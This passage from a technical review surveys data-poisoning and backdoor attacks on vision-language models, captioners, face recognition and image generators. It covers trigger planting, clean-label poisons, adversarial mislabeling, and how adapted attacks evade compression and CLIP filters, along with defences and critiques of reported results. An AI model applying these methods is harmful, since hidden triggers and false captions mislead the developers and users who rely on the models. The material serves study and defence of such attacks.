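The Trump-to-Biden rates for the InternVL models are hard to interpret because these models often refuse to identify people. After the transferred attack, InternVL3.5-8B identified Biden in only 12.0% of his photographs, almost the same rate at which it misidentified Trump as Biden, so an answer of "Biden" was about as likely to come from a photograph of Trump as from one of Biden.

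White-box access is a realistic assumption when a developer starts from a public model and accepts preference pairs from outsiders. The attacker must still know which version of the model the developer will use and get a few hundred pairs into the dataset.

### Cropping, compression and cleaning in preference training

Jian and Yang randomly cropped or resized the poisoned images before training. The Trump-to-Biden attack still had a success rate of about 90% when 3% of the training images were poisoned, and the traffic-light attack was similarly successful at 4%. The effects of JPEG compression varied more between attacks. The Trump-to-Biden attack remained strong at moderate poison rates and the traffic-light attack needed more poisoned images, but the car attack had limited success even at higher rates.

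They changed only the poisoned images. A real developer wouldn't know which images were poisoned and would have to compress the whole dataset, as Xu and colleagues did.

Miao and colleagues tested two stronger cleaning methods in their privacy study. The rate at which the model revealed identities was 94% without protection and 2% when every training photograph was protected. JPEG compression at quality 50 raised the protected rate to 24%. Diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and uses a generator to remove it, raised it to 28%, so most of the protection survived both methods. These perturbations may have been unusually resistant, since the researchers had optimised them to withstand blurring, noise, resizing and cropping.

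### Can a filter find the poisons?

Jian and Yang tested three filters that flag training images with unusual CLIP embeddings. They measured recall, the share of poisoned images that a filter caught when it removed 5% or 10% of the data. Random removal would catch 5% and 10%, respectively. SLOF, the best filter, caught 3.5% and 8.5% with one version of CLIP, and 4.9% and 12.9% with another. The other two, k-Distance and DAO, never caught more than 1%.

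Results this far below chance suggest that the poisons looked more typical than the clean images. This makes sense because outlier filters flag images with few close neighbours, while hundreds of photographs of cars or traffic lights form a dense group. A better warning sign might be an unusually dense group of images with nearly the same question and answer.

Repeated photographs could also reveal the poisoning. At a 5% rate, the attacker used about 614 pairs from fewer than 250 photographs. The method computes a perturbation for each pair, so the training set would contain several copies of the same photograph with slightly different pixels. Repeated photographs in the clean data should have been identical. A developer could look for near-duplicates that aren't exact duplicates, although an attacker could avoid this check by using each photograph only once.

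People are unlikely to spot poisoned images by looking at them. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisons that changed an image but not its label. Shadowcast and DPOison-VL both describe their changes as imperceptible, but neither paper asked people to pick out the poisoned images.

Han and colleagues had much more success with a filter that starts from a few confirmed poisons. It compares each training image with examples an expert has verified as clean or poisoned, giving the most weight to the most similar ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, it found at least 480 of 500 poisons made by feature collision, gradient matching and a third method. It discarded less than 2% of the training data, and the attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time.

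Han and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and a developer would first have to find some poisons. The developer could start from an error. If a model captions a photograph of Trump as Biden, the developer can check whether the model's encoder places any of the training photographs captioned as Biden closer to photographs of Trump than to other photographs of Biden. This should reveal feature collisions like Shadowcast's. It might miss poisons from DPOison-VL, which can work without the encoder placing them near photographs of Trump.

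## Testing for hidden triggers in captioning, face and emotion models

Shadowcast and DPOison-VL cause errors on unaltered photographs, so a tester may find these errors by chance. A backdoored model makes the error the attacker intended only when an image carries the trigger, so it can pass every test on ordinary images.

### How training plants a trigger

A simple backdoor that makes a captioning model call dogs cats takes four steps:

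1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a faint pattern, and an output, such as "cat".
2. The attacker adds the trigger to some training photographs of dogs and changes "dog" to "cat" in their captions.
3. The developer trains the model on all the data as usual.
4. The attacker later adds the trigger to a new photograph of a dog, and the model describes a cat.

Researchers call this a dirty-label attack because the altered captions are false. Training minimises the loss on the clean and poisoned examples together:

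$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D} L(\theta,x,y)+\sum_{(x,y)\in P} L(\theta,x+\tau,y')$$

Here $D$ is the clean data, $P$ the examples the attacker chose, $\tau$ the trigger and $y'$ the false caption. The two sums hardly conflict, because the trigger never appears in $D$. Suppose "dog" leads "cat" by 3 points on photographs of dogs, and training makes the model add 5 points to "cat" when the trigger is present. Then "cat" leads by 2 points on photographs with the trigger, at odds of about 7 to 1, while "dog" still leads at about 20 to 1 on those without it.

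### From one repeated sentence to one changed noun

In *Object-Oriented Backdoor Attack Against Image Captioning*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe an attack first presented in 2022. They used an object detector to find the objects in each photograph and covered them with random noise with a typical strength of 20 levels. They then replaced every caption of the altered photographs with "you are under attack".

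The researchers poisoned 30% of the training images for Show-Attend-and-Tell, an older captioning network. The trigger produced the chosen sentence, or something close to it, for 94.6% of test photographs from Flickr8k and 97.6% from the larger Flickr30k. The paper reports a quality loss of under 1% on clean images, but that holds only for the score that compares single words. BLEU-4, which compares four-word phrases with human captions, fell from 59.1 to 56.7 on Flickr8k and from 64.4 to 63.2 on Flickr30k.

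On Flickr8k, the model also wrote the attacker's sentence for 4.9% of clean photographs, so someone reading the captions of 50 random clean photographs would have a 92% chance of seeing it. The trigger is new random noise each time, so a grainy night photograph might also activate the backdoor, though the paper doesn't test this.

The poisoned data would be even easier to spot, because counting repeated captions would reveal it. Flickr8k has 6,000 training photographs with five captions each, so poisoning 30% of them puts 9,000 copies of one strange sentence into the dataset. Other early triggers were also visible. BadNets, the standard attack that Li and colleagues used for comparison, adds a white square to every poisoned image.

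Fan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Targeted Backdoor Attacks against Image Captioning*, changed only one noun in each caption. "A man sits on the chair" might become "A dog sits on the chair". Their trigger is a 16 × 16 pixel pattern at the centre of the object in a 256 × 256 image, so it covers 0.4% of the image. It changes each pixel value by at most 20 levels.

Changing a single noun made the link harder to learn. When Fan and colleagues adapted five earlier attacks to this task, with 5% of the data poisoned, success ranged from 0.7% to 8.7%. They suggest that the model couldn't tell whether the new noun belonged to the trigger or to something else in the picture. Their own attack makes the link clearer in three ways:

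- They compute the trigger with PGD so that an object detector already mistakes the source object for the target.
- They place it on the object itself. Moving it from the centre to a corner of the object's bounding box cut success from 85.7% to about 50%.
- They add each clean photograph to the training set alongside its poisoned copy, so that only the trigger and the noun differ.

The attack succeeded on 81% to 90% of test photographs across seven combinations of model and dataset. The poison rate was 5% on the Flickr datasets and 2.1% on COCO. BLEU-4 on clean images fell by 0.005 to 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. One Flickr30k result has the same success rate and caption scores as a Flickr8k result for a different model, which is probably a copying error.

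The test sets also seem to have been small. In the experiments on trigger size and strength, nearly all the success rates are consistent with test sets of 63 photographs for Flickr8k and 122 for Flickr30k. A success rate of 86% on 63 photographs has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

More importantly, Fan and colleagues don't report what captions a model trained only on clean data produces for images containing the trigger. They designed the pattern to make a detector identify the wrong object, so some of the success could be an ordinary test-time attack that transferred. Running the triggered images through a clean model would separate the two effects.

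### Leaving the captions unchanged

In a clean-label backdoor attack, the attacker can't write "dog" under a photograph of a person. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CBV*, instead hide features of a photograph containing the trigger in other images, and leave those images' captions unchanged. To make the model write "dog" instead of "people", an attacker would alter images whose captions already mention dogs. The model learns to connect the hidden features with "dog", then writes "dog" when a person appears with the trigger. This resembles feature collision, except that the hidden features include the trigger, so ordinary photographs of people should be unaffected.

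The trigger is one reusable noise pattern, computed on CLIP to make images match their true captions less well. To make each poison, CBV adds noise to a clean photograph and uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to remove it. At every step, it adjusts the generator's usual direction $s_\theta$:

$$s'_\theta = s_\theta + \lambda_I \nabla S_I + \lambda_T \nabla S_T$$

$S_I$ is the CLIP similarity to the triggered photograph, and $S_T$ is the CLIP similarity to the text that describes it. The weights $\lambda_I$ and $\lambda_T$ set how much each affects the result. CBV keeps the changes only in the parts of the image that matter most to a classifier and restores the original pixels elsewhere.

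With 5% of the data poisoned, CBV's trigger put "dog" into 84% to 88% of captions on four models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. Five earlier clean-label methods, designed for image or video classifiers, reached only 7% to 15%. On LLaVA-1.5, CBV succeeded about 60% of the time with 2% of the data poisoned and nearly 80% with 4%.

On clean images, InstructBLIP's CIDEr score fell from 132.4 to 131.3, while LLaVA-1.5's fell from 131.2 to 121.1. Guo and colleagues report almost no loss of ordinary performance, which is fair for InstructBLIP but not for LLaVA-1.5.

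They also leave out the result for a clean model tested with the trigger. Another experiment provides some of the missing evidence, because the attack still succeeded 74% of the time when plain noise replaced the computed pattern. Plain noise would rarely make a clean model detect a dog, so the poisoned training data probably caused most of the errors.

The poisoned images look natural in the paper's examples, but the pixel changes aren't small. The reported image quality corresponds to a typical change of about 16 levels averaged over the whole image, and structural similarity (SSIM) to the originals was about 0.71. The paper calls the changes imperceptible but didn't test this with human viewers. A reviewer might well accept a poisoned image seen alone, but could probably tell it apart from the original if shown both.

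| Attack | Trigger | Training captions | Poison rate | Success | Relative fall in BLEU-4 on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Random noise over every detected object | Replaced with one sentence | 30% | 95–98% | 2–4% |
| Fan and colleagues | Faint 16 × 16 pattern on one object | One noun changed | 2.1–5% | 81–90% | 2–10% |
| CBV | Reusable noise pattern | Unchanged | 5% | 84–88% | 2–3% |

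The success rates measure different things. Li and colleagues counted whole sentences, while the two later attacks succeeded if the target word appeared anywhere in the caption.

### Looking for an unknown trigger

A tester who doesn't know the trigger can look for signs of it in the model's behaviour. STRIP, a common method, blends a suspicious image with many others. A strong trigger keeps forcing the same output, so the model's answers vary unusually little across the blends. This works best when the trigger controls the whole output. Fan and colleagues' trigger controlled one noun, so the rest of the caption still varied, and STRIP couldn't separate triggered images from clean ones. STRIP also failed against CBV.

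Other methods try to reconstruct the trigger. One of them, TIJO, detected only about 30% of CBV's backdoors. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the noise pattern, which is harder to reconstruct than a simple patch.

Retraining or pruning a suspicious model can weaken a backdoor even if the trigger hasn't been found. On Flickr8k, two such methods cut the success rate of an attack by Fan and colleagues from 86% to 59% and 66%. Fan and colleagues call the defences ineffective, and a trigger that works more than half the time is still dangerous, but the reduction is substantial.

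The training data may give better clues. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their paired photographs are a weakness, because a developer could search for nearly identical images whose captions differ by one noun. Checking captions against an object detector could also expose false nouns. Using several detectors would be safer, because the attacker computed the trigger to make one detector detect the object named in the false caption. Neither check would find CBV's poisons, which have truthful captions and no paired originals.

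### Sunglasses and smiles as triggers for a false identity

A trigger can also be something a person wears. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, AAAI 2026) gives the example of an employee whose sunglasses make a face recognition system identify them as the chief executive. The attacker makes small pixel changes to correctly labelled photographs of the executive, none of which needs to show the sunglasses, and adds no photographs of the employee to the training data.

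One version of the attack matches average embeddings:

$$\min_\delta \left\| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(\tilde{x}_i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(x_j+\delta_j)\right\|_2^2$$

Here $f$ is the feature extractor, $\tilde{x}_i$ are photographs of the employee in sunglasses, and $x_j+\delta_j$ are the altered photographs of the executive. Suppose two photographs of the employee map to (5, 1) and (3, 3), which average to (4, 2). The executive's altered photographs could map to (6, 2) and (2, 2), since only the average has to match. Another version uses gradient matching, as DPOison-VL does, so that training on the altered photographs changes the weights the way training on mislabelled photographs of the employee would.

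Dao and colleagues altered 30 photographs for the sunglasses test and 26 for the fake-beard test, less than 0.3% of the training set, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. After full fine-tuning, both versions of the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. Each test used one randomly chosen pair of people and three training runs, so the results don't show how much success varies between people.

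The researchers also used half of their test photographs to compute the poisons, so the success rates may be too high. The changes may also be visible, since Dao and colleagues say that a hard limit on pixel changes often leaves noticeable noise on faces. They propose a smoother alternative, but their main results use the hard limit.

The attacker also needs to know the developer's model. In tests on animal photographs, with a tennis ball as the trigger, poisons computed on ResNet18 worked 81.5% of the time on ResNet18 but at most 0.4% on three other architectures. Computing them on all four architectures together raised success to between 87% and 94% on three models and to 37% on the fourth. Every model attacked was also in the group used to make the poisons, so this doesn't show that they transfer to an unknown architecture.

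In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) used facial expressions as triggers. They labelled smiling photographs of ten people with the same false identity in the training data, so that the model would recognise anyone who smiled as that person. They also tried raised eyebrows, narrowed eyes, a slightly open mouth and filters from a photo app.

Natural smiles caused the false identification in 70% of tests at a poison rate of 33%, and in 90% at a rate of 50%. Each figure comes from only ten test photographs, so the true rate behind the 90% result could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. These poison rates are far too high for an attacker who controls only a small part of a dataset. The researchers instead assumed that an outside company had trained the whole model and planted the backdoor.

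A smile would be hard to keep secret as a trigger, because ordinary users could set off the backdoor by accident when they smile. The clean training photographs were expressionless, so the reported accuracy on clean images is probably a poor guide to accuracy on these users. An unusual combination of expressions would cause fewer accidents, but FaceHack didn't test one.

Both face studies concern models that identify people. FaceHack uses a facial expression as the trigger, but the model's output is a person's name. Neither study shows that an attacker can make a classifier label a sad face as happy.

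### Has anyone poisoned an emotion classifier?

No published work appears to demonstrate clean-label poisoning of a facial emotion classifier with small pixel changes, with or without a trigger. The test-time attacks on these classifiers don't show whether such poisoning would work.

Researchers have planted backdoors in systems for related tasks. Yuan (2025), in *Where the Devil Hides*, used clean-label poisons against deepfake detectors. The triggers suppress the signs of forgery, so the detector learns to rely on the trigger instead. Du (2025) used a strip of white paper tape to control a model that estimates where a person is looking. In speech, *EmoBack* (2024) and *EmoAttack* (2024) used an emotional tone of voice as the trigger. These results make a backdoor in an emotion classifier plausible, but they don't show how many poisoned examples an attacker would need or how visible the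 changes would be.

Shared training could make poisoning easier. In federated learning, each phone trains a copy of the model on its own photographs and sends only the updated weights to a server, which averages them:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_k$$

Here $\theta_k$ are the weights from phone $k$, $n_k$ is its number of training examples and $n$ is the total across all phones. If an attacker controls 10 of 100 phones and every phone has the same amount of data, the attacker controls 10% of each average. If the server trusts the number of examples each phone reports, the attacker can increase that share by reporting more examples than its phones have.

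Sakthivel, Krishnan and Saran (2026), in *Federated Learning, Mobile Emotion Recognition, and Client-Side Data Quality*, warn that some phones may be "adversarial sources" of labels, but the defences they describe come mainly from research on general image tasks. Mo (2025), in *Find a Scapegoat*, used FER2013 in a study of federated learning, but the attack is meant to reveal whose data a model learned from. A master's thesis by Wang is more relevant here because it tests false labels and triggers in decentralised training. Its models recognise facial attributes and locate landmarks in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces.

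Most of the relevant federated research concerns label flipping, in which the attacker gives training images false labels. Perturbations that keep the true label offer little extra concealment here, because the server never sees the photographs. It has to recognise an attack from the updates that participants send. *AntiFLipper* (2025) reports finding every attacker, with no false alarms, when 40% of participants flipped all their labels on the object dataset CIFAR-10. The model still had an average accuracy of 72.0%. Attackers would probably be harder to detect with an emotion classifier, because honest users disagree about expressions and their updates could look like an attacker's.

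### Would noisy labels hide the poisons?

The errors in a dataset such as FER2013 would probably help false labels pass inspection, though no study discussed here tests this. In *InsideOut*, Farabi, Khandaker and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that was right on only 62.8% of FER2013 test faces. It recognised 34% of fearful faces and 42% of sad ones, often confusing both with neutral. A reviewer would have little reason to suspect an attack on finding a sad face labelled neutral, but more reason on finding a broad smile labelled angry.

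Automatic checks would have the same problem. If a developer flagged every image whose label disagreed with a classifier that is 62.8% accurate, the check would flag about 13,350 of FER2013's 35,887 images. If an attacker had mislabelled 1% of the dataset, or 359 images, and the check caught them all, they would still make up less than 3% of the flagged images.

Noisy labels do less to hide clean-label poisons, because the labels on those images already look right. Noise could still help an attacker indirectly, since a developer who sees a few sad faces classified as neutral may blame the dataset and never look for a trigger.

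Other features of FER2013 could make a clean-label attack harder. Its images are greyscale and only 48 × 48 pixels, so each has 2,304 values to alter, about 65 times fewer than a 224 × 224 colour image. An attack that relies on many small changes therefore has fewer to combine, and eight levels of noise may be easier to see on such a small face. Farabi and colleagues also enlarge, crop, rotate and flip the faces before training, which could weaken a delicate perturbation.

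Testers could use FER2013 and its relabelled version, FERPlus, to study the effect of label noise. They could plant the same poisons in both datasets, then compare how often the trigger works and how many poisons reviewers find.

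## Testing whether false captions can poison an image generator

Developers of image generators need millions of accurately captioned pictures, and many now use a vision-language model to write the captions. If a perturbation makes this model misdescribe a picture, the false caption goes into the generator's training data. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) calls this adversarial mislabeling. It poisons the generator through an ordinary test-time attack on the captioning model.

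### How a statue becomes a cat

In the study's main example, the attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker perturbs photographs of statues so that the captioner describes cats, then posts them online.
2. The developer scrapes the photographs and ignores any text that came with them.
3. The captioner writes captions about cats.
4. The developer trains the generator on the photographs and the new captions.
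5. A user asks for a cat, and the generator draws a statue.

The attacker uses the image-to-image method from transfer attacks to move the statue's embedding towards the embedding of a cat photograph. This requires access to the captioner's image encoder but not to the generator.

A simpler attack would be to post unaltered photographs of statues with the text "cat". This works on generators that learn from the text found with images on the web. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports that such attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time with 1,000 mislabelled pairs per concept. But a captioning model would replace "cat" with "statue" based on the image, which makes the pair harmless.

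Shan and colleagues' tool, Nightshade, avoids this problem by keeping the caption correct. It perturbs a photograph of a cat so that the generator's encoder represents it as a statue. The table compares the three attacks when the developer uses a captioner.

| Attack | What a person sees | Caption used in training | Encoder the attacker uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled pair | Statue | Statue | None |
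| Nightshade | Cat | Cat | The generator's |
| Adversarial mislabeling | Statue | Cat | The captioner's |

When Shan and colleagues recaptioned all their training images with BLIP, Nightshade's success rate fell by less than 6%. A more accurate captioner wouldn't have helped, because Nightshade depends on correct captions.

In Nightshade's own tests, the attack succeeded 72% to 90% of the time with 200 poisons when the attacker and the developer used different generators. This contradicts Wu and colleagues' argument that Nightshade's poisons are likely to have little effect on a generator other than the one used to compute them. A more convincing advantage of adversarial mislabeling is that many developers use the same few captioners.

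### How many generators learn from machine-written captions

Wu and colleagues looked up how the developers of 13 generators had captioned their training images. They found no usable information for three (SDXL, Lumina-T2X and FLUX). Nine of the other ten used images from the internet. All eight documented generators from DALL-E 3 (2023) onwards used machine-written captions, and only OpenAI and Google used their own captioners. The other developers used captioners with public weights, so an attacker could compute perturbations on the same model.

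### Misleading the captioner

The researchers attacked three open captioners, LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 on 1024 × 1024 images. They chose 25 pairs of concepts, such as cat and statue, from the 100 most common in each of two image collections. For that pair, an attack succeeded only if the caption named the cat, didn't mention the statue, and CLIP scored it as a closer match to the photograph of the cat than to the photograph of the statue.

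Across the three captioners, the success rate was 71% to 73% on LAION Aesthetics, a collection of web images, and 89% to 93% on Photo-Concept-Bucket, a collection of detailed photographs. Wu and colleagues suggest that the plain backgrounds common in LAION leave less room for a useful perturbation. Both results come from images that CLIP assigned to a single concept with a confidence above 0.99, so the rates might differ for more ambiguous images.

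The wording of the caption request made little difference. The researchers tried five prompts on CogVLM, including one that asked for an accurate caption "without speculation". They scored how well each false caption matched the photograph of the cat, then divided that by the score for the photograph's own caption. The ratio stayed between 0.94 and 0.98, probably because the attack targets the encoder, whose output doesn't depend on the prompt.

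Reducing the budget to 2/255 lowered the ratio from 0.96 to 0.6, even among images the attack mislabelled. An attacker therefore needs a larger budget to produce a detailed false caption rather than just the wrong noun.

### Poisoning the generator

Wu and colleagues then trained four generators on the mislabelled images, poisoning 25 concepts at once. They prompted each generator for pictures of the poisoned concepts and used CLIP to assign each picture to one of the 100 common concepts. The last column gives the share of pictures that CLIP assigned to a concept other than the one requested. For an unpoisoned SD2.1 model, this share was 9%.

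| Generator | Training | Image–caption pairs | Poisons per concept | Share of data poisoned | Captioner | Poisoning success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 | From scratch | About 500,000 | 500 | 2.5% | LLaVA | 97% |
| SD2.1 | Fine-tuning | 12,500 | 125 | 25% | CogVLM | 95% |
| SDXL | Fine-tuning | 12,500 | 125 | 25% | CogVLM | 94% |
| FLUX | Fine-tuning | 12,500 | 125 | 25% | CogVLM | 99% |

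The poisons made up a quarter of the fine-tuning data, although the paper describes 125 per concept as a small number. The other 9,375 pairs were clean, which is at most about 94 on average for each of the 100 common concepts. The data may well have included more images of statues captioned as cats than images of real cats.

The success measure also doesn't distinguish a statue from a badly drawn cat. Wu and colleagues say the pictures often showed the attacker's chosen subject, but they don't report how often. Some of the failures could come from general damage to the generator. When Shan and colleagues poisoned 100 concepts in SDXL with 100 Nightshade images each, FID, an image-quality measure where lower is better, rose from 15.0 to 28.5. Testing unpoisoned concepts would show how much general damage there was, but the mislabeling study gives no such result.

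The SD1.5 test is stronger evidence because the poisons for each concept made up only 0.1% of the data. It was a single training run that took ten days on one graphics card.

Fewer poisons still had a large effect in fine-tuning. On SD2.1, the success rate was 58% with 25 poisons per concept, 82% with 50 and 95% with 125. These counts include only images that had already misled the captioner. At the captioning success rates above, an attacker would need to get 134 to 176 altered images into the dataset to end up with 125 poisons.

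Wu and colleagues also report that their poisons work better than unaltered photographs with false captions written by hand. This holds for SD2.1, where the poisons had a 95% success rate, compared with 85% for the unaltered photographs. The advantage disappears on the larger generators, where the rates were 94% and 93% for SDXL and 99% and 100% for FLUX. The perturbation is mainly useful for getting the false caption written.

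These counts probably don't carry over to a full-sized dataset. In Nightshade's tests on a generator trained from scratch, the number of poisons needed grew with the number of clean images related to the concept, staying at about 2% of it. "Anime" and closely related words accounted for about 0.036% of the 600 million pairs in the LAION collection that Shan and colleagues examined, or about 216,000 images. At that rate, an attacker would need about 4,300 poisons. But in text models, the success of poisoning seemed to depend mainly on the absolute number of poisons. Nobody has measured which pattern adversarial mislabeling follows, which greatly affects whether one person could carry out the attack.

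### Captioners on Azure and Vertex

Perturbations computed on one open captioner misled other captioners less than 1% of the time. The researchers therefore optimised each image against eight CLIP encoders at once, still at 16/255, using a momentum method that improves transfer. The new perturbations misled BLIP-3 on 81% of images, LLaVA on 73% and CogVLM on 19%. LLaVA is a weak test of transfer because it uses one of OpenAI's four CLIP encoders, all of which were among the eight used here.

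The attack succeeded on 42% of images against Microsoft Azure's commercial captioner and 45% against Google Vertex's. The researchers kept only images that had misled the service, collected 125 for each of four concepts, and fine-tuned SD2.1 on them. The poisoning success rate was 82% with Azure's captions and 73% with Google's. The "over 73%" success rate in the paper's abstract refers to this poisoning stage, not to the attack on the captioners.

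Even the 42% and 45% may be too high for a typical concept, because the four pairs of concepts were the ones on which the original attack had misled the open captioner most often.

An attacker can select successful images in the same way. The researchers used five queries per image. At a 45% success rate, finding 125 working images takes about 278 candidates and 1,390 queries, which would have cost about $2 at Google's price of $1.50 per 1,000 captions. Methods that detect attackers by their many similar queries are poorly suited to this attack because they assume thousands of queries per image.

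Wu and colleagues reported their findings to both companies. Microsoft replied that the work had no security impact. The attacks harm customers who train a generator on the captions, though Microsoft's reply is understandable if one considers only the captioning service, where each attack produces one wrong caption.

The Google result may be for a service that is no longer available. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* list the captioning endpoint imagetext@001 as discontinued, with instructions for customers to move to a Gemini model before 30 June 2026. The study doesn't name the Vertex model it tested, but it was probably this one. Microsoft plans to retire the Azure service in September 2028. A newer captioner isn't necessarily safer, since M-Attack-V2 usually misled Gemini 3.8 Flash at the same budget.

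### Compressing, blurring and filtering

All the defence tests used CogVLM, SD2.1 and the same four pairs of concepts. The simplest defence captions an altered copy of each image, then trains the generator on the original image with that caption, so the generator loses no image quality.

Wu and colleagues then adapted their attack to the defences. The adapted attack solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \text{Dist}\big(\phi(\text{JPEG}(x_s+\delta)),\,\phi(x_c)\big)-\alpha\,\text{sim}(x_s+\delta,\,C_c)$$

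Here $x_s$ is the photograph of the statue, $x_c$ is the photograph of the cat, $C_c$ is the cat's caption, and $\phi$ is the captioner's encoder. JPEG is an approximation of JPEG compression that has usable gradients. The first term makes the compressed statue resemble the cat. The second term, with weight $\alpha$, raises the CLIP similarity between the statue and the false caption $C_c$, so that the pair looks well matched.

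| Defence | Captioner misled, basic attack | Captioner misled, adapted attack | Generator poisoned, basic attack | Generator poisoned, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% | 4% | 94% |
| Blur | 11% | 42% | 9% | 76% |
| Random noise | 26% | 63% | 58% | 86% |

Compression appeared to stop the attack completely only when the attacker did not account for it. Blur was the most effective defence against the adapted attack, which simulated only compression. Simulating blur as well would probably make the attack more successful.

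Filtering gave a similar result. The researchers set each filter to discard 5% of clean data, so random removal would catch about 5% of the poisons. The filter for poor image quality caught 6%, and the filter for poor captions caught 1%. Removing pairs on which the generator had an unusually high loss caught 45%. That would leave about 69 of 125 poisons, enough for a success rate above 80% in the earlier SD2.1 test.

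A filter that removed pairs with a low CLIP similarity between image and caption caught every poison from the basic attack but only 6% from the adapted one. It also caught only 13% of the images made for commercial captioners, which weren't adapted to it. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the momentum method, but a simpler explanation is that those images were optimised against eight CLIP encoders, and the filter also relies on CLIP. A developer would do better to check captions with a model unrelated to CLIP, ideally one the attacker can't identify.

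### DiffPure and several captioners

DiffPure, a form of diffusion purification, reduced the adapted attack's success rate on the captioner to 1.7%. The attack had no term to counter DiffPure, so one designed to do so might succeed more often.

Cleaning every image also made the captions of ordinary photographs worse, lowering their average CLIP similarity to the original images from 0.31 to 0.24. Developers often discard pairs below 0.2, which would remove more than a quarter of the training set. SD2.1 fine-tuned on clean images with captions written after DiffPure drew noticeably worse pictures, including one with no birds when the prompt asked for two small birds on rocks by the sea.

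Purifying 50,000 images took more than 26 days on one graphics card, or about 45 seconds each. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) describes a possible alternative that uses ordinary image-editing models and a simple text prompt to remove protective perturbations while keeping the images useful. Wu and colleagues have released their code, so a tester could try this on mislabelled images and compare the captions with those from DiffPure.

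They also tested a captioning system modelled on the one Nvidia used for its generator SANA. Three captioners describe each image, and the system picks one caption, favouring those with higher CLIP similarity to the image. A temperature setting controls how random the choice is.

Always picking the caption with the highest similarity made things worse. The system chose the false caption for 99% of attacked images, because the attack had raised that score. Poisoning success was 84%. With the most random setting, the system chose the false caption 38% of the time and poisoning success was 60%. The 38% is close to the one in three expected if the attack misled only CogVLM and the system chose almost at random.

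A stricter rule would keep an image only if all three captioners named the same subject. The images optimised against eight encoders misled CogVLM 19% of the time, so at most 19% of them could pass. An attacker with all three captioners' weights could optimise against them directly, but would have to mislead all three encoders within one perturbation budget.

### Captioning pipelines in 2026

Machine-written captions have become more common since the study, and the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes their use as an industry standard. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) document one open generator in detail in *i1*. Their main experiments used 168 million images from public datasets, cropped to squares, reduced to 512 pixels a side where larger, and captioned by Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B with a published prompt. An attacker could therefore reproduce the whole captioning step and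 optimise perturbations through the cropping and resizing. Purifying that many images with DiffPure would take about 240 years on the card Wu and colleagues used.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) showed that an attacker can get images into a fixed public dataset by buying expired web domains that the dataset still links to and replacing the images there. The attacker couldn't edit the captions, so the researchers looked for domains whose existing captions suited the attack. If the developer used a captioner to label the downloaded images, that restriction would disappear, because a replacement image could cause the captioner to write a false caption. The attack works only if the developer downloads the images after the attacker has replaced them.

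Developers mostly choose captioners for accuracy and speed. *GPIC* (2026), a collection of 100 million images, used 1,520 ordinary images to compare candidates on counting, spatial relations, reading text and similar skills. None of those scores measures resistance to perturbations, and prompts don't provide that resistance either. *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (2026) gives a prompt instructing the captioner to be "absolutely accurate" and not to imagine anything, much like the prompt that made no difference in Wu and colleagues' test. The prompt in *Lens* (2026) asks for the names of celebrities and landmarks, so a perturbed photograph could attach a false name to a real person.

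Some newer pipelines give the captioner information from other sources. In *JoyAI-Image* (2026), a separate model first reads any text in the picture and passes it to the captioner, which might expose a false caption for a photograph of a shop sign but not for one of a statue. *Pristine Models* (2026) gives the captioner each image's existing ImageNet label and tells it to name the main subject from that label. The caption for a perturbed but correctly labelled photograph of a statue would then probably keep the right noun, although the captioner could still invent other details. This works only for images that already have trustworthy labels, which scraped images usually lack.

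Other pipelines check the finished caption. The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes filtering out badly mismatched captions, and the adapted attack passed this kind of filter. In *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026), which concerns image search, a second vision-language model scores each description from 0 to 10, and the first model rewrites any that score below 5. A perturbation would have to mislead both models to get a false description past this check. But the rewriting model is given the same perturbed image each time, so it may repeat the error.

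Detectors trained on known poisons may be more promising. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to reconstruct the perturbation in an image, then subtracts it. The University of Cambridge reports that LightShed detected 99.98% of images protected with Nightshade. A defender could use the released code for adversarial mislabeling to produce training examples for a similar detector, though an attacker could respond by changing the pattern.

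Wu and colleagues hope that artists will use the attack to discourage scraping, and planned a tool for this called Hemlock. There is clearly demand, since people had downloaded Nightshade and its companion Glaze more than 8.8 million times by June 2025, according to Research in Germany's *Light in the darkness* (2025). However, an artist's perturbation has to keep working on captioners released after the image goes online. No published study appears to have tested the whole chain, from perturbed image to poisoned generator, with a captioner from 2026.

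## Checking whether a reported attack succeeded

A reported success rate depends on how the researchers defined success, what the model did without an attack, and which images they tested. A reader also needs to know whether people could see the change and whether it was still there when the image reached the model. Abstracts often leave these details out, so a reader has to look for them in the methods section and appendices.

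### What counted as success

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a kitchen so that a model will describe a dog running on a beach. The model instead writes, "A kitchen with a dog lying on the floor." The table shows how common criteria would classify this caption, assuming a language model rates its similarity to the target at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The caption differs from the one for the clean photograph | Success |
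| It contains the keyword "dog" | Success |
| It contains "dog", "running" and "beach" | Failure |
| A language model rates its similarity to the target at 0.3 or more | Success |
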